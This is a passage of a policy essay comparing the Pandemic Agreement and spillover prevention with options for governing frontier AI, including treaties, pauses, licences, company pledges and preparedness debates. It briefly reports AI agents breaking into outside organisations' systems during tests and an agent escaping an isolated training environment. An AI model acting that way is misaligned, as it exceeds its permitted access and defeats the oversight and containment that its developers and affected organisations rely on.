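Governments finished the text of the Pandemic Agreement without the United States, and they could do the same for an AI treaty. But an American absence would leave much more of the danger uncovered for AI than for pandemics, as it would with an AI alarm or agency.

The American deals for samples also suggest what a power outside an AI treaty might do. The United States could offer countries chips or access to models on condition that they stayed out of the treaty or ignored parts of it. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a programme to export American AI technology. Those exports could carry such conditions, although that isn't the programme's stated purpose.

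Contracts with companies may partly get around this. Manufacturers' PABS obligations would come from contracts with the WHO, so an American company could in principle sign one even though its government stayed out. A frontier developer could likewise promise an AI body that it would report a loss of control. The US government might forbid it to share some details on security grounds, but a company that wanted to keep its European customers would at least have a reason to ask for permission.

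Fears about sovereignty caused trouble even with governments that stayed. During the talks, campaigners and politicians in several countries claimed that the treaty would let the WHO impose lockdowns and vaccination. Article 22 denies the WHO both powers, but Slovakia, whose prime minister is a critic of COVID-19 vaccines, still demanded the committee vote in May 2025. Secrecy probably doesn't help either. The group drafting the annex had planned to open a meeting to observers for the first time in November 2025, but withdrew their access to the negotiating room at the start of the meeting.

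AI negotiators should expect similar claims, perhaps that a foreign agency will switch off a country's data centres or take its companies' secrets. A treaty about warnings could copy Article 22 with little drawback, since its agency wouldn't need to order anyone to do anything. Such a clause would be harder to fit into a treaty that limited AI development. States could still agree to strict limits, because Article 22 restricts only the WHO's staff, not what countries can agree to. But they would probably want inspectors to check whether the others were complying, and the clause would have to allow inspections.

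### Five years of talks and the pace of AI

Governments decided to negotiate the Pandemic Agreement a year before ChatGPT was released. By the time they missed the first deadline for the annex, AI agents could carry out long programming tasks by themselves. Within months, several developers disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

Ratification will take still longer. The WHO's tobacco convention took effect 21 months after its adoption in 2003, and it needed only 40 ratifications. If the Pandemic Agreement also took 21 months, counting from May 2027, it would take effect in early 2029, more than seven years after governments agreed to write it.

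In November 2026, António Guterres asked for a global framework on AI risk within a year. At the pace of the pandemic talks, governments would adopt a text in about May 2030 and could sign it in about April 2032. An AI agreement might go faster if it had fewer parts or if a disaster frightened governments. But the pandemic talks were slow even though they began after COVID-19 had killed millions of people.

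Part of the delay comes from the legal form. The opt-out rule in the International Health Regulations let the 2024 amendments bind most states within 16 months. Once the Pandemic Agreement is in force, it will allow a similar opt-out for technical annexes. Countries must receive a proposed annex at least six months before the Conference of the Parties votes on it, and they then have another six months to reject it.

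Even that would be slow for AI. If negotiators put a threshold for dangerous capabilities in such an annex, updating it would take at least a year. Open-weight models follow the best closed ones so closely that by the time a stricter threshold took effect, anyone might be able to download a model that crossed it. Rules based on a developer's situation would probably last longer. For example, a duty to warn other governments when a developer can't confirm that it can shut down a system would apply to a model from 2026 or 2032 with the same wording.

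Governments could also start applying an AI treaty before it is in force. The resolution that adopted the Pandemic Agreement urges states to apply its relevant provisions voluntarily if a pandemic emergency comes first. States can go further under international law and agree to apply a treaty provisionally. They applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which governed much of world trade, provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. A few willing countries could apply an AI warning duty in the same way from the day they signed it.

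## Stopping the hazard at its source, in pandemics and in AI

A duty to warn other governments helps once a developer has a problem. Prevention at the source would keep the problem from arising, which for AI means not building certain systems, or at least not building them yet. Public health has the same dispute, with some ecologists and doctors complaining that pandemic policy starts only when people fall ill.

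Bernstein, Ando and colleagues (2022), in *The costs and benefits of primary prevention of zoonotic pandemics*, give two examples of pandemic planning that left out preventing spillover, the passage of a virus from animals to people. In 2020 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a joint initiative of the WHO and the World Bank, called for more vaccines, medicines and tests in a report that did not mention prevention of spillover. A G20 panel on pandemic funding considered only what to do after spillover. *Prevention of zoonotic spillover* (2023) describes a similar emphasis on response in the World Bank's Pandemic Fund and in the talks on the Pandemic Agreement. The finished agreement does require prevention plans, though only as far as each country's resources allow.

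### What it would cost to prevent spillover

In *Ecology and economics for pandemic prevention* (2020), Dobson, Pimm and colleagues estimated that a package of measures would cost $22 billion to $31 billion a year.

| Measure | Cost per year |
| --- | --- |
| End the wild meat trade in China | $19.4 billion |
| Halve tropical deforestation | $1.5–9.6 billion |
| Reduce spillover through livestock | $476–852 million |
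| Monitor the wildlife trade | $250–750 million |
| Detect and control outbreaks early | $217–279 million |
| Run local programmes to reduce spillover | $120–340 million |

Most of the money would go toward ending China's wildlife trade. Wildlife farming there was worth about $20 billion and employed about 15 million people before China banned the eating of wild animals in February 2020. Protecting forests can cost less than expected. Brazil cut Amazon deforestation by 70% between 2005 and 2012 while its soy harvest grew. Some local measures cost very little, such as the bamboo skirts that keep bats from contaminating palm sap with Nipah virus.

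Dobson and colleagues calculated how much the package would have to reduce pandemic risk to justify its cost. If prevention costs *C* a year and a pandemic like COVID-19 does damage *D*, prevention breaks even when it lowers the yearly probability of such a pandemic by *C* / *D*. They put *C* at $30.7 billion and *D* at $11.5 trillion, including lost output and the value of lives lost, so the probability has to fall by 0.00267. That is a reduction of about 27% if the probability starts at 1% a year. Under other assumptions, the necessary reduction ranged from 12% to 76% and exceeded 50% in only one case.

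A newer estimate of the risk makes the target easier to reach. *Responding to Pandemic Risk*, by Sharma, Bertozzi and colleagues, reports a roughly 20% chance of a respiratory pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 in the next decade, or about 2.2% a year. At that rate, and with the same costs and damage, prevention would need to cut the risk by only 12%.

However, a break-even point is only the reduction in risk that prevention would have to achieve to cover its cost. It is not evidence that halving deforestation, for example, would cut pandemic risk by 12% or 27%. Sharma and colleagues note that nobody knows how effective the measures are, which makes it hard to say how much to spend.

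Bernstein and colleagues, many of whom also worked on the 2020 study, tried to avoid relying on a single pandemic. They listed every new animal virus since 1918 that had killed at least ten people and scaled the deaths to today's population. This gave an average of 3.3 million expected deaths a year, which they valued at between $350 billion and $21 trillion, depending on the wealth of the countries affected. Lost income added $212 billion a year. The preventive measures they recommend would cost less than a twentieth of the value of those lives.

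Most of that average comes from the 1918 influenza pandemic, which happened a century ago. Without it, expected deaths fall from 3.3 million a year to 0.4 million. Including it makes sense, since another pandemic that severe could happen. Several of the researchers also work for conservation groups, which want to protect forests whether or not doing so prevents pandemics.

### Why nobody expects to end spillover

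Even these advocates accept that "some amount of spillover will inevitably occur". According to a 2023 review, *One Health*, people are unlikely to be able to eliminate the threat of animal diseases completely. People and animals come into contact in too many ways. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that a person who handles around 400 fruit bats may be exposed to half of the 50 to 60 viruses that circulate in them, and that people in the wildlife trade probably encounter most of those viruses.

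Early detection in animals doesn't solve the problem either. Scientists have tracked H5N1 bird flu from wild birds to poultry and then dairy cattle, but weak precautions on farms let it spread through the herds. Sharma and colleagues point out that farmers can lose a lot of money if officials cull their animals or ban trade, and recommend compensating them.

In *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks*, Bell, von Agris and colleagues (2025) doubt the evidence behind the whole programme. The 2020 study opens by claiming that two new viruses a year have spilled over into humans for a century. Bell and colleagues note that its source counted viruses by the date scientists discovered them, which depends on laboratory methods and funding as well as on how often viruses spill over. The 2022 study more carefully says that scientists "detected" two a year.

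Bell and colleagues also think the link with deforestation is weak. Nipah virus emerged in Malaysia on a pig farm with mango trees, which attracted bats from a considerable distance, so preserving the nearby forest might not have helped. They acknowledge a study that found an association between Ebola outbreaks and recent forest loss. Their criticism seems fair for forests, but it applies less to making farms and live-animal markets safer, because those measures act directly on contact between people and animals.

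Supporters of prevention also sometimes overstate their case by comparing budgets alone. *Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Emerging Viral Zoonotic Diseases, 2016–2026* compares $10.3–11.5 billion a year for prevention with $30.1 billion for managing pandemics, and calls this a three-to-one advantage. But a smaller budget is an advantage only if it averts at least as much harm, and the two totals don't show whether it does.

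### Viruses arise by accident and frontier models by decision

Bat viruses reach people through the daily activities of millions of hunters, farmers and traders, some of whom depend on wild meat for protein. By contrast, a frontier model exists only if a company's executives approve a training run. Only a few companies can currently afford such a run, and they need scarce chips from a handful of suppliers.

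In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on how developers build it and how societies govern it, and rejects the idea that building it carries a fixed chance of disaster. He concludes that companies should build it carefully. Someone who accepted the same premise but thought companies couldn't build AI safely could conclude that they should stop.

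The closest comparison in public health is therefore a laboratory that works with dangerous viruses. Sharma and colleagues note that officials can only sample the contacts between people and wildlife, because there are so many, but can watch every high-risk laboratory. They recommend compulsory safety standards, licences and incident reports for such laboratories.

In October 2014 the United States paused federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause three years later, after creating a review process. The pause shows that a government can halt risky research before it causes a disaster. But it applied only to federal money, so privately funded and foreign laboratories could carry on.

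### Competition, open weights and cheaper training

The same gap worries opponents of an AI pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the first of two essays, Amodei (2026) argues that not building the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. In the second essay, quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

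If the United States alone stopped AI development for two years, a Chinese company could take the lead, and the pause might only move the danger elsewhere. Spillover prevention has no real equivalent of this problem. If Brazil protects its forests, no other country gains an advantage by letting more viruses reach its own people.

This is a strong argument against a long halt by one country, but a much weaker one against a halt that both countries agree to. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, starts from the same short lead and reaches the opposite conclusion. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require a deal with China. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible, try very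 hard to negotiate, and, if the talks failed, resume as slowly as it could without losing to China.

Such a deal is a long way off. The two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes, but a hotline doesn't limit what anyone builds.

For open-weight models, prevention has to happen before the developer publishes the weights. A rule that covered only companies with closed models would leave a gap within about a year, when open models caught up.

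The number of possible developers will also grow as training takes less computing power. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today, the level at which California's law applies, would take a tenth as many in a little over two years. A limit on computing power would have to tighten steadily to keep developers from training the same model.

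Preventing dangerous AI may eventually become more like preventing spillover, with too many sources for anyone to control them all. But the first system with a new dangerous ability will probably come from a developer with a very large number of chips. Governments can still regulate those companies, and could use the time before others catch up to fix vulnerable software, screen DNA orders and learn how to control such systems.

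### Prohibitions, red lines and licences

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Hinton and Bengio had also signed the 2023 statement that compared AI with pandemics, but the 2025 statement went further by calling for a halt to a particular technology.

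The signatories didn't specify who would enforce the prohibition or how anyone would know that a system was getting close to superintelligence. Detecting this is hard because a company can approach superintelligence through a series of ordinary-looking improvements.

A month earlier, more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures had made a narrower proposal, asking governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines that AI must never cross. Possible red lines include bans on AI copying itself without permission and on AI controlling nuclear weapons. By early December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement. A ban on self-copying would let companies keep building more capable models, so its value would depend on whether tests could reveal that a model was able and inclined to copy itself.

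Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed more ordinary regulation in September 2026. A company would need one licence to develop a system and another to release it, and would have to guarantee each time that the system was safe and controllable. Executives could face criminal charges if their systems caused significant harm. Governments would also halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The development licence matters most for prevention at the source because it would also cover models that a company never releases.

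### What Anthropic and OpenAI offered in November 2026

On 30 November 2026 the two companies separately announced their own steps. Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches human intentions). No incident had prompted the delay. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable.

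Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". But *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he wants to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve too. A law would also require a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

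The AI Futures Project modeled how much delay these steps would cause. It estimated that the six-week training delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, largely because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept to it while AI took over AI research. It would then delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

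These forecasts are very uncertain, and the group that made them favours a pause. Days of delay are also an incomplete measure, because the risk could fall even if the model arrives almost on time, provided Anthropic spends the six weeks making its model weights harder to steal. Still, two or three days is very little next to the years the AI Futures Project thinks are necessary. The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He compares the situation to driving towards a canyon in thick fog at 90 km/h, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when the driver needs to stop.

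OpenAI proposed that frontier developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it.

OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure. Companies can calculate it easily, but two models with the same score might differ greatly in what they can do as agents. The proposal is also closer to a starting point for negotiation than to a limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the company didn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company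 that broke the rules. OpenAI says only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

OpenAI argues that it needs shared rules so that careful companies don't fall behind, which is a reasonable argument for a law. Amodei wants governments to be able to block the training, internal use or public release of a model. Lifland supports this, although officials would have to make judgements that the science of AI risk can't yet settle. The AI Futures Project has more confidence in capping the computing power that companies use for AI research, which has the advantage that nobody needs to decide how dangerous a particular model is.

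### Lowering the chance of harm or limiting the damage

A simple model helps to compare prevention with response. Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe, *m* the share of the harm that a response would avert, and *D* the damage if nobody responded. Then

expected loss = *p* × (1 − *m*) × *D*.

The numbers in the table are illustrative, and *D* is 100 throughout.

| Case | *p* | *m* | Expected loss |
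| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0.10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Better prevention | 0.08 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Better response | 0.10 | 0.6 | 4 |
| Irreversible harm | 0.10 | 0 | 10 |
| Irreversible harm with better prevention | 0.08 | 0 | 8 |

In the reversible case, better prevention (cutting *p* by a fifth) and better response (raising *m* from 0.5 to 0.6) each reduce the loss by a fifth, so a government should start with whichever costs less. It doesn't need to know *p* to make that choice, because each reduction is a fifth whether *p* is 10% or 0.1%. That's useful for AI, where nobody can estimate *p* well. A government does need some idea of *p* to decide how much to spend in total.

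The break-even formula for spillover is a version of this model. The damage from COVID-19 was what remained after governments responded, so the *D* in that formula corresponds to (1 − *m*) × *D* in this model. If the world became much better at responding to pandemics, preventing them would be worth less.

If an AI catastrophe were irreversible, because it killed everyone or people permanently lost control, *m* would be 0 and only lowering *p* would help.

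Nobody knows in advance which kind of catastrophe to expect. Suppose one in five catastrophes would be irreversible and a response would avert half the harm from the others. The expected loss is then 0.10 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) × 100 = 6. Better prevention lowers it to 4.8, and better response lowers it to 5.2. Even a perfect response would leave a loss of 2. The case for prevention is even stronger if the irreversible catastrophes are also the largest, which seems likely.

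Surveillance can still be worth funding, because early warning also lowers *p* when it leads someone to stop. Suppose tests identify 40% of dangerous models in time, and developers halt work on half of those. Then *p* falls from 0.10 to 0.08, the same improvement as in the table. OpenAI says it did something like this in September 2026, when it paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from an isolated training environment. If developers ignored every warning, *p* would stay at 0.10, much as detecting H5N1 in cattle did not stop its spread.

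The model also assumes that *p* and *m* are independent, but they may not be. Confidence in the response could make developers less careful, and talk of preparedness could weaken support for prevention.

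## Whether preparing for AI catastrophe concedes that it will happen

Opponents of emergency planning sometimes argue that a government rehearsing for a disaster has already accepted it. Applied to AI, their objection combines four claims:

- Planning for an AI catastrophe presupposes that it will happen.
- Planning moves responsibility from developers to the public.
- Planning draws money and attention away from prevention.
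- Planning makes dangerous development look acceptable.

Someone could accept one of these four claims and reject the others. All of them depend partly on how people react to talk of preparedness, which researchers can study with experiments. They also depend on what the plans contain, who pays for them and what they replace.

### Fire codes, fire escapes and OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a frontier safety policy and, like some other documents about "preparedness", has little to do with coping with a disaster. It tracks models' ability to help with biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and speed up AI research. A model that reaches a "High" threshold needs safeguards before release. At a "Critical" threshold it needs them during development too, and OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified good enough safeguards.

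Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks an ability only if the resulting harm would be immediate or if nobody could feasibly remedy it. So it uses "preparedness" mainly for cases in which a response would come too late. OpenAI also uses the word in its ordinary sense of getting ready to respond. If a model could help experts create a dangerous new pathogen, OpenAI promises to halt development and contribute to "pandemic preparedness".

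Zhang and colleagues, who prefer fire-resistant building codes to fire escapes, use the word much as OpenAI does.

"Resilience" is an equally loose term. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, groups resilience measures by whether they help society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt afterwards. Its examples of resistance include screening DNA orders to stop people from buying dangerous genetic sequences, which many people would call prevention. The report treats resilience as one of several layers of defence, alongside safeguards in AI models and risk management at AI companies.

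Critics misread the title of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework if they take it as a sign of resignation, whether or not OpenAI keeps its promises. The four claims are stronger against plans for responding after something has gone wrong.

### Planning without predicting

After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the sociologist Andrew Lakoff, writing for the SSRC, an American social science organisation, described preparedness as both an ethos and a set of techniques, such as warning systems and simulations. Planners use these techniques for threats they can't necessarily avoid, for which it is "not a question of if, but when". Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, similarly said on the podcast Trending Globally that people should "conceive of disasters as imminent and not a surprise".

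Planners can prepare for an event without expecting it, so preparing for an AI catastrophe doesn't concede that one will happen. *Preparing for the Next Emergency* (Lakoff 2007) points out that preparedness typically deals with events whose probability nobody can calculate. An insurer needs to know roughly how often houses burn down, while a planner needs only a serious possibility. Few passengers conclude from a ship's lifeboats that it will sink. "When, not if" is accurate for hurricanes on the Gulf Coast, but for an AI catastrophe it would be a forecast that the plans don't need.

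Writers on AI do treat some events as inevitable, but usually ones smaller than a catastrophe. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper, Jackson (2026) assumes a future of "inevitable normal AI accidents". The phrase comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that complex, tightly connected systems will have accidents whatever safety devices they use. Jackson has in mind incidents that cost from millions to billions of dollars, well short of a national or global catastrophe, which is a modest assumption after the break-ins of 2026.

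Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, come closer to conceding something important. They divide the path to an AI harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, somebody uses it dangerously, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Adaptation means intervening in the last three steps. In their example, criminals use AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving them access to secret files. The company can act at each step:

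- **Avoidance:** make the names and contact details of its staff harder to find.
- **Defence:** train staff to recognise such emails.
- **Remedy:** keep some false documents on its servers, so that stolen files are less useful.

These measures reduce the expected harm while "holding fixed which AI capabilities are created and how they diffuse".

An engineer who calculates how a house would fare in a large earthquake isn't predicting one. Similarly, Bernardi and colleagues make no claim about how likely their scenarios are, and they want adaptation to complement limits on AI. Their definition of adaptation holds the dangerous capability fixed, which is an ordinary way to study one cause at a time. It doesn't assume a catastrophe, because avoidance and defence can still prevent one. But prevention at the source would change the capability itself, so an official who read only the adaptation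 plan might think that nobody had a choice about building the model.

Bernardi and colleagues expect capabilities to spread because training keeps getting cheaper. Training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained a total of 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 did. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan go further in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, writing that frontier capabilities will "inevitably" become widely available. That's probably right for anything a frontier model can already do, since open-weight models follow so closely. But it doesn't settle whether a company should build the first model with a new and dangerous ability.

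### Who has to act and who has to pay

In 1982 the phone book in Plattsburgh, a small city near an air force base in New York State, included nuclear evacuation instructions. Zuckerman (1982), in *The Last Picture Show*, reported that some residents were to drive to a school in a nearby town, leaving their pets behind and bringing work clothes, soap, toilet paper, credit cards and their wills. Governments had created the danger through their decisions, but families had to do much of the work of surviving it. Robey (2017) describes how nuclear weapons led Americans to argue about who was responsible for their survival.

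Some experts on ordinary disasters want individuals to do more to prepare. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, argued that people must stop seeing preparedness as purely the government's job. It hoped this change in attitude would also lead to larger government programmes.

For AI, Jackson draws on civil defence and on the campaigns after the 11 September 2001 attacks. People would check important advice from an AI system, keep some money in an account that their AI agent can't reach, and report misbehaving AI through a scheme modelled on "See Something, Say Something". Jackson also gives a longer list of precautions for businesses, and notes that the maker of a faulty agent may have to fix its mistakes.

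Critics can find better evidence in Kapoor and Narayanan, who write that one advantage of resilience is that it "does not impose costs on AI companies". Schools, hospitals and power companies would need stronger defences, and governments would have to provide much of the money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that developers have little incentive to pay for resilience because they bear only part of the cost of the risks they create.

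Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase about costs is too strong even for their own proposals. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, lists transparency rules for developers, mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protection among the policies that build resilience, and all of these cost developers something.

The people who take precautions also don't have to pay for them. Only a hospital can install a patch on its own computers, but a levy on frontier developers could cover the cost. Liability law could also make developers pay after an accident.

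Cars are an encouraging precedent because they show that measures to limit harm after a crash begins can increase what manufacturers owe the public. According to *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a companion essay to Bernardi and colleagues' paper, road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Drivers had to accept speed limits and new attitudes to drink-driving, but seat belts, crumple zones and airbags also helped, and manufacturers had to build those in. Narayanan and Kapoor note that in the early decades of the car, people hadn't considered safety the manufacturer's responsibility.

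The second claim is true of some AI plans, but the fault is avoidable. A plan that includes advice on how people can protect themselves, but no rules on what developers must do or pay, will leave most of the burden with the public.

### Competition for money and attention

If a government had a fixed budget for AI safety, each pound for emergency planning would be a pound less for prevention. In practice both are tiny next to what companies spend on building AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares known spending on resilience with the wider industry:

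| Funder | Amount | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK AI Security Institute | Up to £4 million | Grants for projects that protect societal systems |
| Anthropic | $10 million | Research and policy ideas on AI's economic impact |
| OpenAI | $50 million | AI literacy, community projects and economic opportunity |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion pledged | Several causes, including technical work on resilience |
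| OpenAI's Stargate project | $500 billion pledged over four years | Data centres and other infrastructure |

It isn't clear how much of the foundation's $25 billion will go to resilience. None of these figures is evidence that resilience has taken money from prevention. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation, but that doesn't show whether the money would otherwise have gone to cutting emissions.

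Deciding not to build a system takes little public money anyway. It mostly takes political attention, and here the third claim is more plausible.

After Katrina, Lakoff expected the inquiries to focus on flood defences, evacuation plans and communication between agencies. Poverty in New Orleans had helped turn the storm into a catastrophe, but someone whose main question is "are we prepared?" has little reason to ask about poverty. Lakoff developed the point with Stephen Collier in a 2021 book, *The Government of Emergency*. Lakoff told Nucho in *Succeeding through Failure* that preparedness "succeeds even when it fails". When a response goes badly, officials order more exercises and better warning systems, and nobody asks whether preparedness was the right approach.

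After an AI disaster, an inquiry of this kind would examine how soon the developer warned the government and whether hospitals had working backups, but it might never examine whether anyone should have trained the model. American emergency planning makes that omission more likely because it covers "all hazards". In the late 1970s the government merged its planning for floods, earthquakes, industrial accidents and enemy attacks, since all of them require early warning, coordination and recovery. The merger makes sense for people who run shelters, but it puts events nobody can stop, such as earthquakes, on the same list as things people decide to do. China's national emergency plan does the same by listing AI security among the dangers to monitor.

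So far, though, AI doesn't fit Lakoff's pattern very well. After the break-ins of 2026, some people asked for better incident reports and others for licences and limits on development. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) criticises discussion of AI safety for concentrating "almost entirely on prevention and alignment". The ecologists and doctors who want more work on spillover say pandemic policy has had the opposite bias.

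That could change as governments get more involved. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* recommends resilience partly because it is "highly tractable", whereas slowing AI down is politically contentious. A minister might well agree and fund a few drills instead of confronting the industry.

### Resilience instead of restrictions, and the reverse

Narayanan and Kapoor openly want other defences to replace what they call nonproliferation, policies that limit who can get powerful AI, such as licences, export controls and bans on open-weight models. They argue that such limits will become impossible to enforce as training gets cheaper, and that if the limits leave everyone dependent on a few companies' models, a flaw in one model will affect all its users. They also argue that nonproliferation distracts governments from better defences.

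Narayanan and Kapoor divide their policies by how well each would work if they were wrong about AI. Most are "no regret" policies, such as early warning systems and more technical expertise in government. Others, including support for open-weight models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing these cautiously while staying ready to change course. But nobody can recall weights once they are public, so a change of course would come too late for any model already released. Here resilience conflicts with prevention even if the two don't compete for funding.

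Narayanan and Kapoor accept that conflict because they regard a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI as speculative. They argue that organisations will make a system prove itself on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. The break-ins weaken that argument, because the agents entered outside companies' systems during tests, before anyone had decided to trust them with such access.

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, takes the opposite side. When asked in January 2026 how society could become resilient to AI, he objected that the question assumed people would still exist (Krueger, 2026). He thinks AI could well cause human extinction, perhaps with a probability above 50%, and writes that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". He calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI.

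Krueger makes almost the reverse of the first claim, arguing that people who plan for resilience have left out the worst catastrophe rather than resigned themselves to it. That is a fair criticism of plans that assume a recovery phase. In the expected-loss model, a response averts nothing if the outcome is extinction. But Krueger's conclusion holds only for measures that start to work after extinction has become unavoidable. Stronger computer security or a tested way to cut off an AI system's computing power could keep an incident from getting that far. Both would also be useful in every future where people survive, including one where governments agree on a ban and somebody breaks it.

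### Civil defence and nuclear war

The argument that preparation makes a danger acceptable is much older than AI. During the Cold War, American planners such as Herman Kahn held that the threat of nuclear retaliation would deter the Soviet Union only if the United States had real plans for fighting a nuclear war and rebuilding afterwards. Kahn developed the scenario method for this purpose and called it "thinking about the unthinkable". Public health agencies later adopted the method, so the pandemic exercises that AI policy now borrows descend partly from nuclear war planning.

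In January 1980 the historian Michael Howard made a similar case for Britain in a letter to *The Times*. The United States was about to station cruise missiles there, which Howard thought made a limited Soviet strike on Britain quite possible. He argued that such a strike would cause so much political turmoil that nobody would believe Britain would retaliate. Protecting much of the population would, in his view, make the threat of retaliation credible again, so he called civil defence on that scale "an indispensable element of deterrence".

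*Protest and Survive* (Thompson, 1980), a pamphlet for the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, reprinted the letter and argued against it. Thompson, also a historian, agreed that the missiles would attract an attack, but noted that Howard never said what the protective measures were or how well they would work. In Thompson's reading, civil defence would only keep the survivors orderly between the first strike and the retaliation. *Civil Defence* (Bolsover, 1982), another pamphlet for the campaign, concluded that the only real defence was to get rid of the weapons.

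In the United States, the dispute was over President Reagan's plan to spend $4.2 billion on civil defence over seven years, mainly on evacuating about 400 cities and other likely targets. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) estimated that 80% of Americans would survive a major attack if they evacuated first, and 40% if they didn't. Physicians for Social Responsibility replied that blast, heat and radiation would kill even people in shelters. The Defense Monitor's *President Reagan's Civil Defense Program* (1982), from a research centre critical of military spending, described the programme as a way to show that the country was ready to fight and survive a nuclear war.

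James Holton, FEMA's head of public affairs, complained to Zuckerman that people would say nuclear war was horrible and must be prevented, but wouldn't go on to say, "But if there is one…". His request was reasonable, and people could grant it without approving of nuclear war. But Howard's letter shows that civil defence could have a second purpose, since its supporters valued it partly for making a nuclear threat more credible.

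FEMA's own planners also accepted that visible preparations could be dangerous. They had a film about surviving an attack ready for broadcast in a crisis. They preferred that local stations show it, because a national broadcast at Washington's request might look like preparation for war and make the crisis worse.

It is harder to show that civil defence made the public more willing to accept nuclear war. Holton said that people who used to be moderate or favour stronger defences had turned against anything to do with nuclear war, so FEMA had to plan "in a low-key way". In Britain, Thompson adapted his title from the government's advice booklet, *Protect and Survive*, which was an easy target for the disarmament campaign. Detailed instructions for burying the dead may frighten people more than they reassure them. If preparation made nuclear war more acceptable to anyone, it was probably to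 strategists more than to the public.

### When resilience becomes a reason to go ahead

In AI, the counterparts of the strategists are the executives and officials who decide whether to build and release a model. For them, resilience can be an argument for going ahead. Bernardi and colleagues argue that a society that has adapted can allow more open release of AI models and enjoy more of the benefits. That's sensible if the defences work, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little evidence on how well resilience measures work for AI. A developer that relied on them would therefore have little basis for judging how much protection they provide.

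Preparing for an AI catastrophe could also lead developers to take more risks, which could cancel out the benefit. If better emergency plans cut the damage from a catastrophe by 20%, and developers then take risks that make one 25% more likely, the expected loss is unchanged. Catastrophes that no response could mitigate would also have become more likely. A company deciding whether to release an AI system should therefore count only existing, tested defences.

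Jackson writes that a country that copes well with AI accidents has an advantage over its rivals. As in Howard's argument, this makes the ability to endure harm part of a competitive strategy. But the same argument gives countries a reason to slow down, because a country that adopts AI later and more carefully could overtake early adopters that suffer damaging accidents.

OpenAI's framework can also support either reading. OpenAI said the first version was meant to determine "when and how it is safe to proceed with development and deployment", which makes going ahead sound like the normal outcome. The company originally said it wouldn't release any model with more than a "medium risk". In 2025 it replaced that limit with a rule that lets it release a model with "High" abilities if it judges the safeguards sufficient. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were divided over the changes.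 Better preparation thus lets the company release models with more dangerous abilities, but the framework also sets out when it should stop.

### Plans to stop, and drills that fail

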